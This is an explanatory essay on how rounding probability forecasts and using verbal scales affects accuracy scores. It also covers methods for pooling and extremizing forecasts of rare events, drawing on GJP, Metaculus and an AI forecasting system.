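Much of the gap between the 85.8% and the 1.8% comes from dividing by small Brier scores. If rounding moves a calibrated forecaster's 2% to 7.1%, the midpoint of the lowest category, and her 45% to 50%, her expected Brier score rises by almost the same amount on both questions, 0.0026 and 0.0025. But her expected score before rounding was 0.0196 on the first question and 0.2475 on the second, so the percentage losses are 13% and 1%.

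Averaging percentage losses across questions exaggerates the contrast further. Suppose a group scores 0.001 on one question and 0.199 on another, and rounding adds 0.004 to both. The losses are 400% and 2%, which average 201%, but the group's average score rises only 4%, from 0.100 to 0.104.

The superforecasters' mean loss of 40.4% must likewise come mostly from questions on which they already scored close to zero. Rounding to seven equal categories moves no forecast by more than 7.1 points, so it can raise a perfectly calibrated forecaster's expected score by at most 0.0051, which is 5.5% of the superforecasters' average score of 0.093. The medians are a better guide to a typical question, and they still differ widely, at 32.2% for the outer categories and 1.0% for the middle.

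Across all forecasters, rounding the most extreme forecasts slightly improved the score on the median question. Overconfidence explains this. The ordinary forecasters Moore and colleagues studied were wrong 16% of the time when they said 100%. Rounding a forecast of 0% to 7.1% improves the expected Brier score if the event happens more than 3.6% of the time, so rounding would have helped these forecasters a lot.

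The mean loss is positive because rounding can worsen a score by an unlimited percentage but improve it only by a limited one. If the event happens, moving a forecast from 0 to 7.1% improves its score by 14%, from 1 to 0.86. If the event doesn't happen, the score worsens from 0 to 0.005, an infinite percentage increase. A few questions that nearly everyone got right can therefore outweigh many on which rounding helped.

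Under the log score, the improvement for ordinary forecasters was larger, 1.1% on average and 7.5% at the median. Superforecasters still lost 55% at the median in the outer categories. Rounding extreme forecasts reduces the losses of overconfident forecasters but discards information from the rest, so an agency can't choose a sensible scale without knowing which kind of forecaster it employs.

Rounding reduced superforecasters' accuracy in all seven categories, and ordinary forecasters lost the most accuracy in the categories next to the outermost ones. These results support Friedman and colleagues' statement that their finding doesn't depend on extreme probabilities, although the size of the effect does depend on them for superforecasters, whose percentage losses shrink steadily toward the middle.

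Friedman and colleagues classified 109,240 very easy forecasts, about 12% of the total, as "lay-ups". These gave probabilities of at most 5% or at least 95% within two weeks of a question's close. In the 2015 draft, rounding lay-ups caused very large percentage losses. The draft left out four questions on which every superforecaster's lay-up was exactly 0, where the loss would have been infinite. Removing the lay-ups changed the overall results little. Losses were smaller for longer-range forecasts but followed the same pattern.

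None of this tests differences below 1%, because the finest scale in the study is the 101 whole percents from 0 to 100. The superforecasters' results are good evidence that 2% and 12% should not share a category, but they don't show that anyone can tell 0.1% from 0.01%.

### Midpoints, zeros and missing significance

Replacing a forecast with the midpoint of its category makes sense if forecasts are spread evenly across the category, but near zero they usually aren't. Suppose half of the forecasts in the lowest category are 1% and half are 5%, and all are well calibrated. Replacing them with their average, 3%, raises the expected Brier score by 0.0004, while replacing them with the midpoint, 7.1%, raises it by 0.0021. About a fifth of the larger increase comes from merging the two forecasts, and the rest comes from using the midpoint instead of the average.

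Friedman and colleagues checked this by using the average forecast in each category instead of the midpoint, and their conclusions held. According to the 2015 draft, the change reduced the losses for most groups but left them statistically significant. Which method is more realistic depends on the reader. A reader who knows that analysts usually mean about 1% by "remote" will lose less accuracy than one who takes the midpoint of the official range.

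The log-score results depend on how forecasts of 0 and 100% are handled. Friedman and colleagues had to replace them before scoring and used 1% and 99%, which is itself a form of rounding and affected 19% of the data. If 16% of those forecasts were wrong, as in the sample of Moore and colleagues, moving them from 1% to 7.1% would improve their average log score by 35%. If the replacement had been 0.1%, the improvement would have been 56%. Rounding looks better the closer the replacement is to 0, and no replacement is obviously right, because nobody knows what the forecasters meant by 0%.

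In earlier work, GJP's researchers rounded forecasts to the nearest 5, 10 or 33 percentage points. Superforecasters' scores became significantly worse with rounding to the nearest 10, while other groups showed no significant decline until the nearest 33. This doesn't establish that ordinary forecasters' finer distinctions carry no information, because coarser rounding could still have worsened their scores by an amount too small to reach statistical significance.

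But the expected loss from rounding is tiny compared with the effect of chance on individual outcomes. Suppose a calibrated forecaster answers each question once, with probabilities near 50%. Rounding to the nearest 5% raises her expected Brier score by about 0.0002, while chance shifts the difference between her rounded and unrounded scores by about 0.014 on a typical question. She would have to answer about 19,000 independent questions before the expected loss reached two standard errors.

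| Rounding to the nearest | Expected Brier cost | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.0002 | 19,000 |
| 10 points | 0.0008 | 4,800 |
| 33 points | 0.0093 | 430 |

Studies with many forecasters per question need fewer questions, because the forecasters' rounding errors partly cancel. But a sample of a few hundred questions can still easily miss a real loss of accuracy from fine rounding.

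The figure of 11.3 categories for superforecasters has the same limitation and is best read as a minimum. People who answered more questions appeared to need more categories, and Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of this comes from experience and how much from having more data.

The last digit of a forecast can be useful even when the forecast contains random error. If a forecaster's numbers are typically off by three percentage points, the error adds 0.0009 to her expected Brier score. Rounding to the nearest 5% adds another 0.0002 and removes none of the original error. If she can't decide between 10% and 15% and says 12%, that is her best guess, and it can be better than either alternative even if she isn't accurate to one point.

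### Rounding in log odds

All these categories divide the scale by percentage points. The pseudonymous writer niplav (2023), in *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, objects that such a scale can treat 96% and 99.99999% as close together, just like 51% and 55%. In log odds, the first pair is about 80 times as far apart as the second. On this view, a forecaster's precision should be measured by how far her log odds can move before her score gets noticeably worse.

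Rounding in log odds means converting the probability to log odds, rounding to the nearest multiple of a fixed step, and converting back. With a step of 1, the permitted values below 50% are 27%, 12%, 4.7%, 1.8%, 0.67%, 0.25%, 0.09% and so on. They never reach 0, so the loss in log score from rounding is always finite.

niplav found rounding unreliable as a way of measuring precision, because it can improve a forecast by luck. A 75% forecast of something that happens gets a better score if rounding takes it to 77%. Very coarse rounding also sends every forecast to 50%, which helps anyone who was doing worse than chance. niplav's alternative was to add random noise to the log odds, score the results, repeat this many times, and increase the noise until the average log score had worsened by 0.01.

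| Source of forecasts | Width of the noise in log odds |
|---|---|
| GJP surveys | 1.50 |
| PredictionBook | 1.32 |
| GJP markets | 1.28 |
| Metaculus | 1.19 |

A smaller number means the forecasts could tolerate less noise, which niplav interprets as greater precision. For the GJP surveys, the noise could turn a 1% forecast into anything from 0.5% to 2.1%, and a 50% forecast into anything from 32% to 68%.

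For a calibrated forecaster, a small shift of δ in log odds worsens the expected log score by about p(1−p)δ²/2. The same shift therefore does about 25 times as much damage at 50% as at 1%, so forecasts in the middle of the scale largely determine how much noise the average score can tolerate. The extreme forecasts could have been much less precise without noticeably changing that average, so it would be wrong to infer that 1% forecasts are reliable to within a factor of two.

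A commenter on *Precision of Sets of Forecasts* proved that adding this kind of noise always worsens the expected log score, though not always the Brier score. The proof holds whatever the outcomes were, so made-up forecasts would also show some "precision" on the test. Another commenter doubted that precision is a single constant, and thought someone using the Brier score might well reach a different conclusion about rounding by percentage points.

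Log odds are a poor way to measure precision, but they are still a sensible scale for rounding small probabilities. If a forecaster uses only 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%, and rounds to the nearest of these in log odds, no probability within that range will change by more than a factor of about 1.6. Rounding to whole percents is finer than this at 40% but far too coarse at 0.4%.

### Official verbal scales

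Phrases without agreed meanings can lose more information than any rounding rule. Before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the plan's chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean favorable odds. Official scales are supposed to prevent such misunderstandings by tying each phrase to a range of probabilities.

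| US term | US range | British term | British range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to below 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
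| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to below 100% |

The British ranges come from the Probability Yardstick, published in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). They have gaps between them, so an analyst who thinks an event has a 7% chance has to choose between "remote chance" and "highly unlikely". The American ranges have no gaps, but they stop at 1% and 99%. Taken literally, ODNI's rules give an analyst no term for a 0.1% chance. In practice she would presumably write "remote", as her British counterpart would.

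The American scale is fairly close to one that would spread the loss from rounding evenly under the log score. The approximation for small errors implies that such a scale needs categories with widths proportional to √(p(1−p)). Seven such categories would have boundaries at about 5%, 19%, 39%, 61%, 81% and 95%, and the American boundaries are 5%, 20%, 45%, 55%, 80% and 95%. This helps explain why rounding to the scale reduced the accuracy of GJP's forecasters so little.

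It also shows why a good average score is the wrong test for rare disasters. If a reader takes "remote" to mean 3% when the right probability is 0.1%, her expected log loss rises by 0.026. If she takes "unlikely" to mean 32.5% when the right probability is 20%, it rises by 0.039. By this measure the second error is worse, although the first overstates the risk thirtyfold and the second by less than a factor of two.

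Other parts of government do need to separate risks within the bottom category. A document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) describes how the national risk assessment may exclude a risk if its reasonable worst-case scenario has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring over the next one to two years. The Probability Yardstick calls both a risk just below that threshold and a risk of 1 in 25 a "remote chance", although the latter is thousands of times as likely. The document also misprints 1 in 100,000 as 0.00001% instead of 0.001%, which makes the threshold a hundred times too low.

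The UK government prefers words because most intelligence judgments don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% might seem too precise. Evidence on whether numbers mislead people is mixed. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) ran survey experiments with national security professionals. Those who read numerical probabilities became less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering information, contrary to what critics of numbers feared. But those who estimated probabilities themselves were more overconfident when they used numbers, especially if they were poor at the task.

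Everyone in the GJP study gave numbers, which Friedman and colleagues rounded afterward. The results therefore show what a reader loses when somebody rounds an existing number, but not whether the same forecasters would have thought differently if they had chosen between "remote" and "very unlikely" from the start. The officials Friedman studied, though, were badly overconfident when they used phrases, too.

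Many analysts may not use the official scales. A practitioner who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalls in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage used the Directive 203 framework, which the writer calls restrictive and cumbersome. Analysts often just wrote "likely" or "unlikely". If readers take these words in their everyday sense, the scale has about two categories, and the 31.4% loss in the GJP data is a better guide to the damage than the 0.7% loss.

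### When rounding changes a decision

Suppose a company can spend $5 million on protection that would certainly prevent a $1 billion loss. The protection is worth buying if the probability of the loss is above 0.5%. Rounding costs money only if it moves the forecast across that threshold.

| Right probability | Reported | Decision | Expected cost of rounding | Brier cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | Don't buy | $15 million | 0.0004 |
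| 0.1% | 1% | Buy | $4 million | 0.000081 |
| 2% | 7.1% | Buy | None | 0.0026 |
| 0.4% | 0 | Don't buy | None | 0.000016 |

In the first row, the company saves $5 million but accepts an expected loss of $20 million, so rounding costs it $15 million. In the second, it spends $5 million to avoid an expected loss of $1 million, so rounding costs it $4 million. Rounding worsens the Brier score by far the most in the third row but does no harm there, because the company would buy protection at either 2% or 7.1%. The log score doesn't match the decision either, since its penalty is infinite in the last row, where rounding to 0 doesn't change what the company does.

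A verbal scale can cause both kinds of error. A manager who reads "remote" as 3% will buy protection against every risk labeled "remote". If the true probability is 1 in 100,000, the company spends $5 million to avoid an expected loss of $10,000. A manager who reads "remote" as "safe to ignore" will never buy protection. If the true probability is 5%, going without it costs the company $45 million in expectation.

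Overstating risks is cheaper in a single case, but the cost adds up when a company makes the same decision many times. If it has 100 sites, each with a 0.1% risk that somebody has rounded up to 1%, it will spend $500 million to avoid expected losses of $100 million.

The forecaster often doesn't know the threshold. A second company facing the same $1 billion loss might have to pay $50 million for protection, which is worth buying only if the probability of the loss is above 5%. Rounding 2% down to 0 does this company no harm, but rounding it up to 7.1% wastes $30 million, the reverse of the first company's position. An analyst who writes for both should report 2%. Anyone who later combines her forecast with others then won't have to guess what a 0 or a "remote" meant.

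## Combining forecasts that are close to 0 or 1

Suppose five engineers estimate the probability that a dam will fail within a year as 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 10%. The town needs one number before it can decide about repairs. The simplest ways to combine the forecasts are the mean of the probabilities, the median, and the geometric mean of the odds. The last method averages the log odds and converts the result back to a probability.

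The five forecasts have a mean of 2.72% and a median of 1%. Their log odds are −6.91, −5.29, −4.60, −3.89 and −2.20, which average −4.58. That corresponds to odds of about 1 to 97, or a probability of 1.02%.

If repairs cost $2 million and would certainly prevent a $100 million loss, they are worth making when the probability of that loss is above 2%. The town would repair the dam if it used the mean, but not if it used either of the other methods.

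### What one forecaster can do to the result

The methods give different results because they differ in how much influence each forecaster has. The engineer who said 10% contributes 2 of the 2.72 percentage points in the mean, and the engineer who said 0.1% contributes almost nothing. In log odds, both forecasts are far from the rest, so both noticeably affect the average.

| Change to the five forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
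|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.72% | 1% | 1.02% |
| 10% becomes 20% | 4.72% | 1% | 1.20% |
| 0.1% becomes 0.001% | 2.70% | 1% | 0.41% |
| 0.1% becomes 1% | 2.90% | 1% | 1.61% |
| 0.1% becomes 0 | 2.70% | 1% | 0 |

The fourth row shows the result when the engineer who believes 0.1% rounds her forecast up to 1%. Rounding this one forecast out of five raises the geometric mean by more than half. The arithmetic mean rises only slightly, but that is because it hardly reflects the difference between 0.1% and 1% even without rounding.

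The last row is worse, because a single forecast of 0% makes the pooled forecast 0%, however high the other four are. The only exception is when another engineer enters 100%. The geometric mean of the odds is then undefined, because the log odds being averaged include both minus infinity and plus infinity.

A common remedy is to replace forecasts of 0% and 100% with 1% and 99% before averaging. In *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, a paper on combining geopolitical forecasts, Powell, Satopää and colleagues say they know of no principled way to choose the replacement. With five forecasters, replacing the 0% with 1% gives a pooled forecast of 1.61%, while 0.01% gives 0.64% and one in a million gives 0.26%. Making the replacement ten times smaller lowers the pooled odds by 37%.

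Powell and colleagues avoid infinite log odds by averaging the probabilities first and taking the log odds of the mean, which is finite unless every forecaster says 0 or every forecaster says 1. But the highest of several low forecasts then dominates the mean again. The median also avoids infinities, as long as fewer than half of the forecasters enter 0, but it doesn't reflect how far each forecast is from the middle. If there is time, it is better to ask the engineer what she meant by 0.

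### Which average suits which disagreement

The mean is right if the town thinks that exactly one of the engineers understands the dam and has no idea which. The 10% estimate then has a one-in-five chance of being the right one, which contributes 2 percentage points to the mean, so the mean is at least 2% however low the other four estimates are.

The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if all five forecasters are assessing the same danger and their log odds contain random errors in both directions. Averaging the log odds cancels these errors, whereas in percentage points the errors on the high side are much larger.

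The choice of scoring rule also bears on how to combine forecasts. Reporting the mean of the five forecasts always gives a better expected Brier score than picking one at random, and the improvement is the same whether or not the dam fails. The geometric mean of odds does the same for the log score, improving the expected score by 0.018 in the example. Someone who would choose the log score because they care about the difference between 1% and 0.01% therefore has some reason to prefer the geometric mean too.

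Another argument for the geometric mean of the odds is that it gives the same result whether the engineers update on new evidence before or after the town combines their forecasts. Suppose an inspector finds a crack that leads every engineer to multiply their odds of failure by ten. The geometric mean of their odds is then also multiplied by exactly ten. The mean of their probabilities, however, depends on the order. Updating the pooled 2.72% gives 21.9%, while averaging the five updated forecasts gives 16.9%.

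This argument is weaker than it looks. The engineer who said 10% thought a crack more likely than the others did, so finding one is a reason to trust her more. If the town raises her weight accordingly, the mean also comes to 21.9% either way. The geometric mean passes the test only if everybody's weight stays the same, which ignores what the crack revealed about the engineers.

### Why averages are often too timid

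All three methods give a result between the lowest and the highest forecast. That can be wrong even when every forecaster is well calibrated. Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that a weighted average of calibrated probability forecasts is miscalibrated and underconfident whenever it gives weight to at least two forecasters who sometimes disagree. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, extended the result to forecasts of any quantity, such as next quarter's GDP.

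The proof is short. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, let X₁, X₂ and so on be the forecasts, and let A be their average with weights w₁, w₂ and so on. A calibrated forecast's covariance with the outcome equals its own variance, so

cov(A, Y) = w₁ var(X₁) + w₂ var(X₂) + …

But averaging cancels some of the differences between forecasters, so the variance of A is smaller than the right-hand side unless the forecasters always agree. If A were calibrated, the two would be equal. Because A varies too little, a one-percentage-point difference in A goes with a difference of more than one point in how often the event happens.

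For example, suppose 1% of dams fail, and two inspectors each examine one end of every dam. Each inspector finds a crack in half of the dams that are about to fail and in 5% of the sound ones. Suppose also that the two inspectors' findings are independent once we know whether a dam will fail. Working alone, a calibrated inspector puts the probability of failure at 9.2% after finding a crack and 0.53% after finding none.

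| Inspectors who find a crack | Mean | Geometric mean of odds | Dams that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 9.2% | 9.2% | 50.3% |
| One | 4.9% | 2.3% | 5.0% |
| Neither | 0.53% | 0.53% | 0.28% |

When both forecasters find a crack, each gives a 9.2% chance of failure, so every kind of average is also 9.2%. Yet half of those dams fail, because two separate cracks are much stronger evidence than one.

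*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes two effects that pull average forecasts toward 50%. The first is random error on a bounded scale, which distorts the mean but not the median or, arguably, the average of the log odds. The second is that each forecaster moves her estimate toward 50% to allow for her ignorance of what the others know. This affects all three methods, because no average can restore information that every forecaster left out.

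The median can therefore help to distinguish the two causes. If pushing the mean of a group's past forecasts toward 0 or 1 would have made it more accurate but pushing the median would not, random error is the more likely explanation. If both would have improved, the forecasters probably had different evidence.

### Extremizing

Extremizing is meant to correct for this timidity. The usual formula is

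pooled log odds = a × average log odds

with a factor a above 1. It is the same formula that Mandel and Barnes used to recalibrate a single source, the Canadian intelligence unit, applied here to a group. Setting a to 2 squares the odds.

*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) derived an aggregator with a single parameter of this kind and applied it to geopolitical forecasts by more than 1,300 experts. Estimates of the best factor for those data range from about 1.2 to 3.9. Factors in that range change a pooled forecast of 60% to between 62% and 83%, and the five engineers' 1.02% to between 1 in 240 and 1 in 56 million.

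A factor fitted to geopolitical questions mostly reflects forecasts in the middle of the scale, because the choice of factor barely changes the Brier score near 0. Squaring the odds turns the engineers' 1.02% into 0.011%, but if the true probability was 1.02%, this mistake worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0001. Tournament organizers could therefore adopt a factor that badly distorts 1% forecasts without noticing.

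The theorem also assumes that forecasters are calibrated, but they often aren't. When individual forecasters in the Good Judgment Project said 95%, they were right only 90% of the time. If each forecaster in a group is overconfident, the underconfidence introduced by averaging partly cancels the error, and extremizing the average brings the error back.

### How much the forecasters' information overlaps

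*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2016) explains why no single factor can suit every group. In its example, a basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Somebody draws one at random, flips it and gets heads. The probability that the coin is two-headed is then 2/3.

If two forecasters see the same flip come up heads, each forecasts 2/3, and the right pooled forecast is also 2/3. If they see two different flips of the same coin, both heads, each still forecasts 2/3, but the right pooled forecast is 4/5. The individual forecasts are identical in both cases, so no formula that uses only those forecasts can be right in both.

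To model realistic groups of forecasters, Satopää and colleagues treat the evidence as many tiny pieces, some for the event and some against it. The event happens if the total is positive. Each forecaster sees the sum of some of the pieces. The less the forecasters' pieces overlap, the more extremizing their average forecast needs.

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, give a formula for a similar model. If k forecasters are equally well informed and the correlation between what any two of them know is ρ, the weights on their transformed forecasts add up to

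k / (1 + (k−1)ρ)

This can serve as a rough extremizing factor for log odds. It has the same form as the rule for how many independent questions a set of related questions is equivalent to. For the five engineers, the factor is 5 if they know entirely different things, 2.5 if the correlation is 0.25, 1.7 if it is 0.5, and 1 if they all know the same things.

The correlation between experts who read the same reports and trained at the same schools is probably well above 0.5. Lichtendahl and colleagues point out that this fits a finding from the Good Judgment Project that extremizing did little to improve the forecasts of superforecaster teams, which were good at sharing information.

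The right way to combine forecasts depends on how the forecasters' information interacts, as well as how much of it overlaps. One engineer may know that a spillway gate is stuck, and another that a record storm is coming. Either fact alone might leave the risk of dam failure at 1%, while the two together could make failure likely. Satopää and colleagues construct a case of this kind in which two forecasters' probabilities stay the same while the right combination of them changes. Many accidents happen only when several things go wrong at once, so combining probabilities without combining the reasons behind them is especially risky for rare disasters.

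### Moving away from the base rate

The usual formula has a more basic fault when events are rare. It multiplies log odds by a factor greater than 1, which moves forecasts away from 50%, where log odds are zero. But a forecaster who knows nothing specific about an event should say 50% only if such events happen half the time.

Satopää and Ungar consider a region where it rains on 20% of days. If the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the forecasters have seen signs of rain. If they have seen different signs, the pooled forecast should be above 30%, but the usual formula lowers it. Satopää and Ungar therefore define extremizing as moving a forecast away from the event's base rate, and Lichtendahl and colleagues use a similar definition.

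In log odds, with b for the log odds of the base rate, the corrected formula is

pooled log odds = b + a × (average log odds − b)

The two inspectors' findings are independent once we know whether the dam will fail, so the right factor is 2.

| Inspectors who find a crack | Squared odds, away from 50% | Factor of 2, away from the 1% base rate | Dams that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.0% | 50.3% | 50.3% |
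| One | 0.054% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Neither | 0.0028% | 0.28% | 0.28% |

The corrected formula gives the exact answer in every row. The usual formula's answers are about 50 to 100 times too low. Its error matters most in practice when both inspectors have found a crack, because it reduces their 9.2% to 1.0%, as if they had found nothing unusual.

For the five engineers, the answer now depends on how often such dams fail.

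| Base rate | Factor of 1.73 | Factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.036% | 0.011% |
| 5% | 0.31% | 0.20% |
| 1% | 1.03% | 1.04% |
| 0.1% | 5.4% | 9.6% |

If 1% of similar dams fail each year, the engineers' 1.02% hardly changes, because on average they have found nothing that distinguishes this dam from the others. If only 0.1% fail, the same five forecasts suggest that this dam is more likely to fail than the others. When the odds are squared, the choice of base rate changes the result by a factor of about 900, which is far more than the choice between mean, median and geometric mean changes it.

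The formula requires the base rate that the forecasters started from, and for many rare events nobody knows it. If the engineers started from different base rates, part of their disagreement comes from those rates rather than from their views about the dam. A town that can't settle on a base rate within a factor of ten has no good way to extremize, and it is safer to use the average unchanged.

### When the pooled forecast should be less extreme

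Lichtendahl and colleagues explain the correction as a way to remove double counting. Each forecaster starts from the base rate and adds what she has learned, so an average of k forecasts gives the base rate too much influence. Removing the k−1 extra copies of the base rate moves the result away from it.

Evidence that all the forecasters share is also counted more than once, and removing the extra copies can move the combined forecast back toward the base rate. In one example, two analysts forecast whether a borrower will default. Before seeing any data, they consider every default rate equally likely, so an analyst who has seen d defaults among n loans forecasts (d+1)/(n+2). Each analyst has seen two loans, one of which they have both seen.

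The first analyst saw two defaults and forecasts 75%, while the second saw one and forecasts 50%, so their average is 62.5%. Both of the first analyst's loans defaulted, including the shared one, so the second analyst's other loan must have been repaid. Two of the three loans therefore defaulted, and the right forecast is 60%. That is closer to the starting point of 50% than the average is, so the pooled forecast should be less extreme than the average. Lichtendahl and colleagues call this adjustment anti-extremizing.

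The same thing can happen with a rare event. Suppose two inspectors both know about the same crack in a dam, which makes the odds of failure ten times higher. Each also finds reassuring evidence at a different end of the dam, which halves the odds. If both start from 1%, each estimates 4.8%, so the average is also 4.8%. But the right answer is 2.5%, because the crack should be counted once and the reassuring evidence from both ends should be included.

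Lichtendahl and colleagues tested a flexible version of their method on two datasets in which the forecast event happened less than half the time. One contained about a million home loans that the US mortgage company Fannie Mae acquired in 2007, of which 8.5% defaulted. The other contained about 73,000 used cars bought by the retailer Carvana, of which 12.3% were defective. Three statistical models made the forecasts. The best combination moved the average forecast away from the base rate about 80% of the time and toward it about 20%.

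The new method improved the average log score only slightly over the plain mean, by 0.9% on the loans and 1.4% on the cars. A weighted average of log odds with no base rate did almost as well, scoring 0.2329 on the loans against the new method's 0.2327. An older method that extremizes a weighted average of the probabilities did slightly worse than the plain mean on the loans.

These results support the theory only modestly. The three models were trained on the same data, so they shared most of their information, which left little room for improvement. A mistake about the reference point matters more as events get rarer, but the base rates in both data sets were well above 1%, too high to show how much more.

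Averaging also hides a small group who disagree with everyone else, such as the one engineer of the five who said 10%. Powell and colleagues' method measures how lopsided the forecasts are, beyond what their average and spread alone would suggest, and adds a term that moves the pooled forecast toward or away from the minority. Results on past questions determine the direction, because dissenters know more than the rest in some groups and less in others. The method uses more of the information in the forecasts than a fixed factor does, but for events with a 0.1% chance, it would take thousands of resolved questions to learn whether the pooled forecast should move toward a lone pessimist.

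### A worst-case factor and the argument over Metaculus

A factor chosen because it worked best on old questions may not work on new ones. To avoid this problem, Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden looked in 2021 for the factor that does best in the worst case. In their setup, an adversary sees the pooling method and then chooses what each expert knows to make the method perform as badly as possible. The one restriction is roughly that each additional expert must add less new information than the one before. As the number of experts grows, the best factor for multiplying the pooled forecast's distance from the experts' common starting point approaches the square root of 3, about 1.73.

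The restriction rules out the stuck gate and the storm, where the second fact is worth more once someone knows the first. The result also concerns estimates of quantities, judged by squared error. In *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, Sevilla (2021) applied it to log odds, and acknowledged that this step was his own and not part of the proof. Neyman himself raised doubts about this use of the result. He thought that a measure related to the log score would be a better target than squared error, that it was unclear what the starting log odds should be, and that the factor should ultimately come from data.

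Neyman also suspected that groups whose forecasts vary little need less extremizing, since agreement often means that the members know the same things. This is another reason to doubt that the same extremizing factor suits every group. The two inspectors who both find a crack are an exception, because their forecasts need a lot of extremizing even though they agree perfectly.

Sevilla tested the idea on 899 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus, giving more weight to recent forecasts.

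| Method | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Mean, extremized by 1.60 | 0.112 | 0.355 |
| Geometric mean, extremized by 1.55 | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, away from 50% | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, away from 36% | 0.106 | 0.340 |

Sevilla concluded that extremizing the average log odds was a sensible default. The geometric mean beat the plain mean by 0.022 in log score, but the gap shrank to 0.005 when Sevilla extremized each by roughly its best factor. Most of the geometric mean's advantage therefore seems to come from being more extreme, and a group that wasn't already underconfident might gain little from using the geometric mean.

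Giving recent forecasts extra weight mattered more than the choice of average. Without that weighting, the geometric mean's log score was 0.410 instead of 0.370.

It is less clear that extremizing would help on future Metaculus questions. On a similar set of about 850 questions, a factor of 2.5 worsened the geometric mean's log score from 0.370 to 0.386, although a factor of 1.5 improved it. Metaculus's forecasts were clearly underconfident before 2020 and much less so afterward, so extremizing may improve forecasts on old questions but be unnecessary on newer ones. When someone repeatedly chose the best factor for the last 100 questions and applied it to the next ones, the results over about 200 questions were almost the same as those of the unextremized geometric mean.

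That objection is fair for any factor fitted in hindsight, but it is weaker against the best method in the table. That method used Neyman and Roughgarden's factor and moved forecasts away from 36%, the share of questions on which the event happened. Sevilla knew that share only because the questions had already resolved, but it had been fairly stable over time, so a forecaster could have estimated it in advance.

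A commenter, AlexMennen, thought the historical rate was easier to justify than 50%, and suggested two ways to find a starting point when there isn't one. One is to use the group's earlier forecast on the same question. The other is to ask well-calibrated people who know little about the subject, and use their average as the starting point for the experts. Both could work for rare events, although people who know little about a risk may also be the most easily swayed by the form they answer on.

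For Metaculus, choosing 36% over 50% changes a forecast by only 0.42 in log odds when the factor is 1.73. If the base rate were 1%, choosing 1% over 50% would change it by 3.4, which multiplies the odds by 29. The Metaculus test therefore provides very little evidence about forecasts near 0, where the choice has its largest effect.

### Correcting pooled language-model forecasts

Developers of AI forecasting systems face the same problem, because they usually run a language model several times on each question and combine the answers. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten agents search the news independently. A supervising agent looks for disagreements between them, searches for facts that might settle them, and changes the average forecast if it is highly confident it should. A final step extremizes the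 result by a factor of 1.73.

The final step is meant to correct hedging. Alur and colleagues found that language models tend to give forecasts too close to 50%, even when the evidence is strong, and they suspect that the models learn this from training on human feedback. Changing the instructions hardly helped, so they used Platt scaling, a standard method that applies a linear function to the log odds. Platt scaling without a constant term is the same as extremizing.

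The correction lowered the average Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076 (5.6%) on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets and public data. A factor learned from a different set of questions lowered it only to 0.1104. Using the median of ten runs instead of the mean made much less difference, with scores of 0.1138 and 0.1140. A single run scored 0.1182.

It isn't surprising that the averages were so close, since ten runs of one model have the same training and find many of the same articles. On its own, that much overlap in information would make the right factor close to 1. The gain must come largely from correcting a bias the runs share, which is closer to recalibrating a single source than to combining separate evidence.

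Hedging can't be the whole explanation, though, because extremizing also improved the superforecasters' median forecasts on the same benchmark. The best factor was 1.72 for the superforecasters, almost the same as the one the system used, and 2.27 for the system.

Most of the improvement came from forecasts between 20% and 40% and between 60% and 80%. Near-certain forecasts contributed almost nothing. As Alur and colleagues point out, moving a correct forecast from 99.5% to 99.9% improves its Brier score by only 0.000024. For the same reason, the test couldn't detect harm to near-certain forecasts. A factor of 1.73 turns 99.5% into 99.99%, which implies that surprises are about 48 times rarer. If 99.5% was right, this change worsens the expected Brier score by just 0.000024, but it worsens the expected log score by 0.014.

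In one of the report's examples of hedging, the researchers limited a model to information from before late July 2024 and asked whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the world record for the 50-meter freestyle a month after that date. The model used the record's age, 14 years, to estimate a 0.13% chance per week of somebody breaking it. It then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknown risks, and Cielo kept the record.

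At 0.13% per week, the chance of losing the record within the month was about 0.6%, so 3% looks too cautious. But extremizing by 1.73 turns the 3% into 0.24%, less than half the rate the model had calculated from history. The month also included the Paris Olympics, when a new record was more likely than usual. Extremizing removes sensible caution along with the excess because the formula doesn't distinguish between them.

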